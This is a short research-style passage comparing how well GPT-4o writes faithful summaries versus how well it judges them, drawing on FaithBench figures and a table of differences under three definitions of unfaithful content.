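Research on facts recalled from memory offers little guidance on the gap between writing and judging summaries. Song and colleagues found no gap for one family of models on a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found one, but only for facts that appeared to a certain extent in a model's training data. A summariser is given the source, so how often a fact appeared in its training data should matter less.

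The data for a better test already exist in FaithBench (Bao et al., 2024 preprint), which includes GPT-4o as both a writer and a detector. FaithBench scored GPT-4o as a writer under three conventions but as a detector under only one, which counted unwanted and questionable content as unfaithful. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy as a detector was 56.3%.

| What counts as unfaithful | GPT-4o's faithful summaries | 56.3% minus that share |
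|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 60.7% | −4.4 |
| Unwanted or questionable | 47.5% | +8.8 |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 34.4% | +21.9 |

Only the middle row uses the same convention for writing and judging. Even there, the gap of +8.8 points was measured with a detector that performs only slightly better than chance, on passages selected because detectors disagreed about them. To fill in the other two rows properly, researchers would have to rescore GPT-4o's existing verdicts under each convention, but they wouldn't need new annotations.
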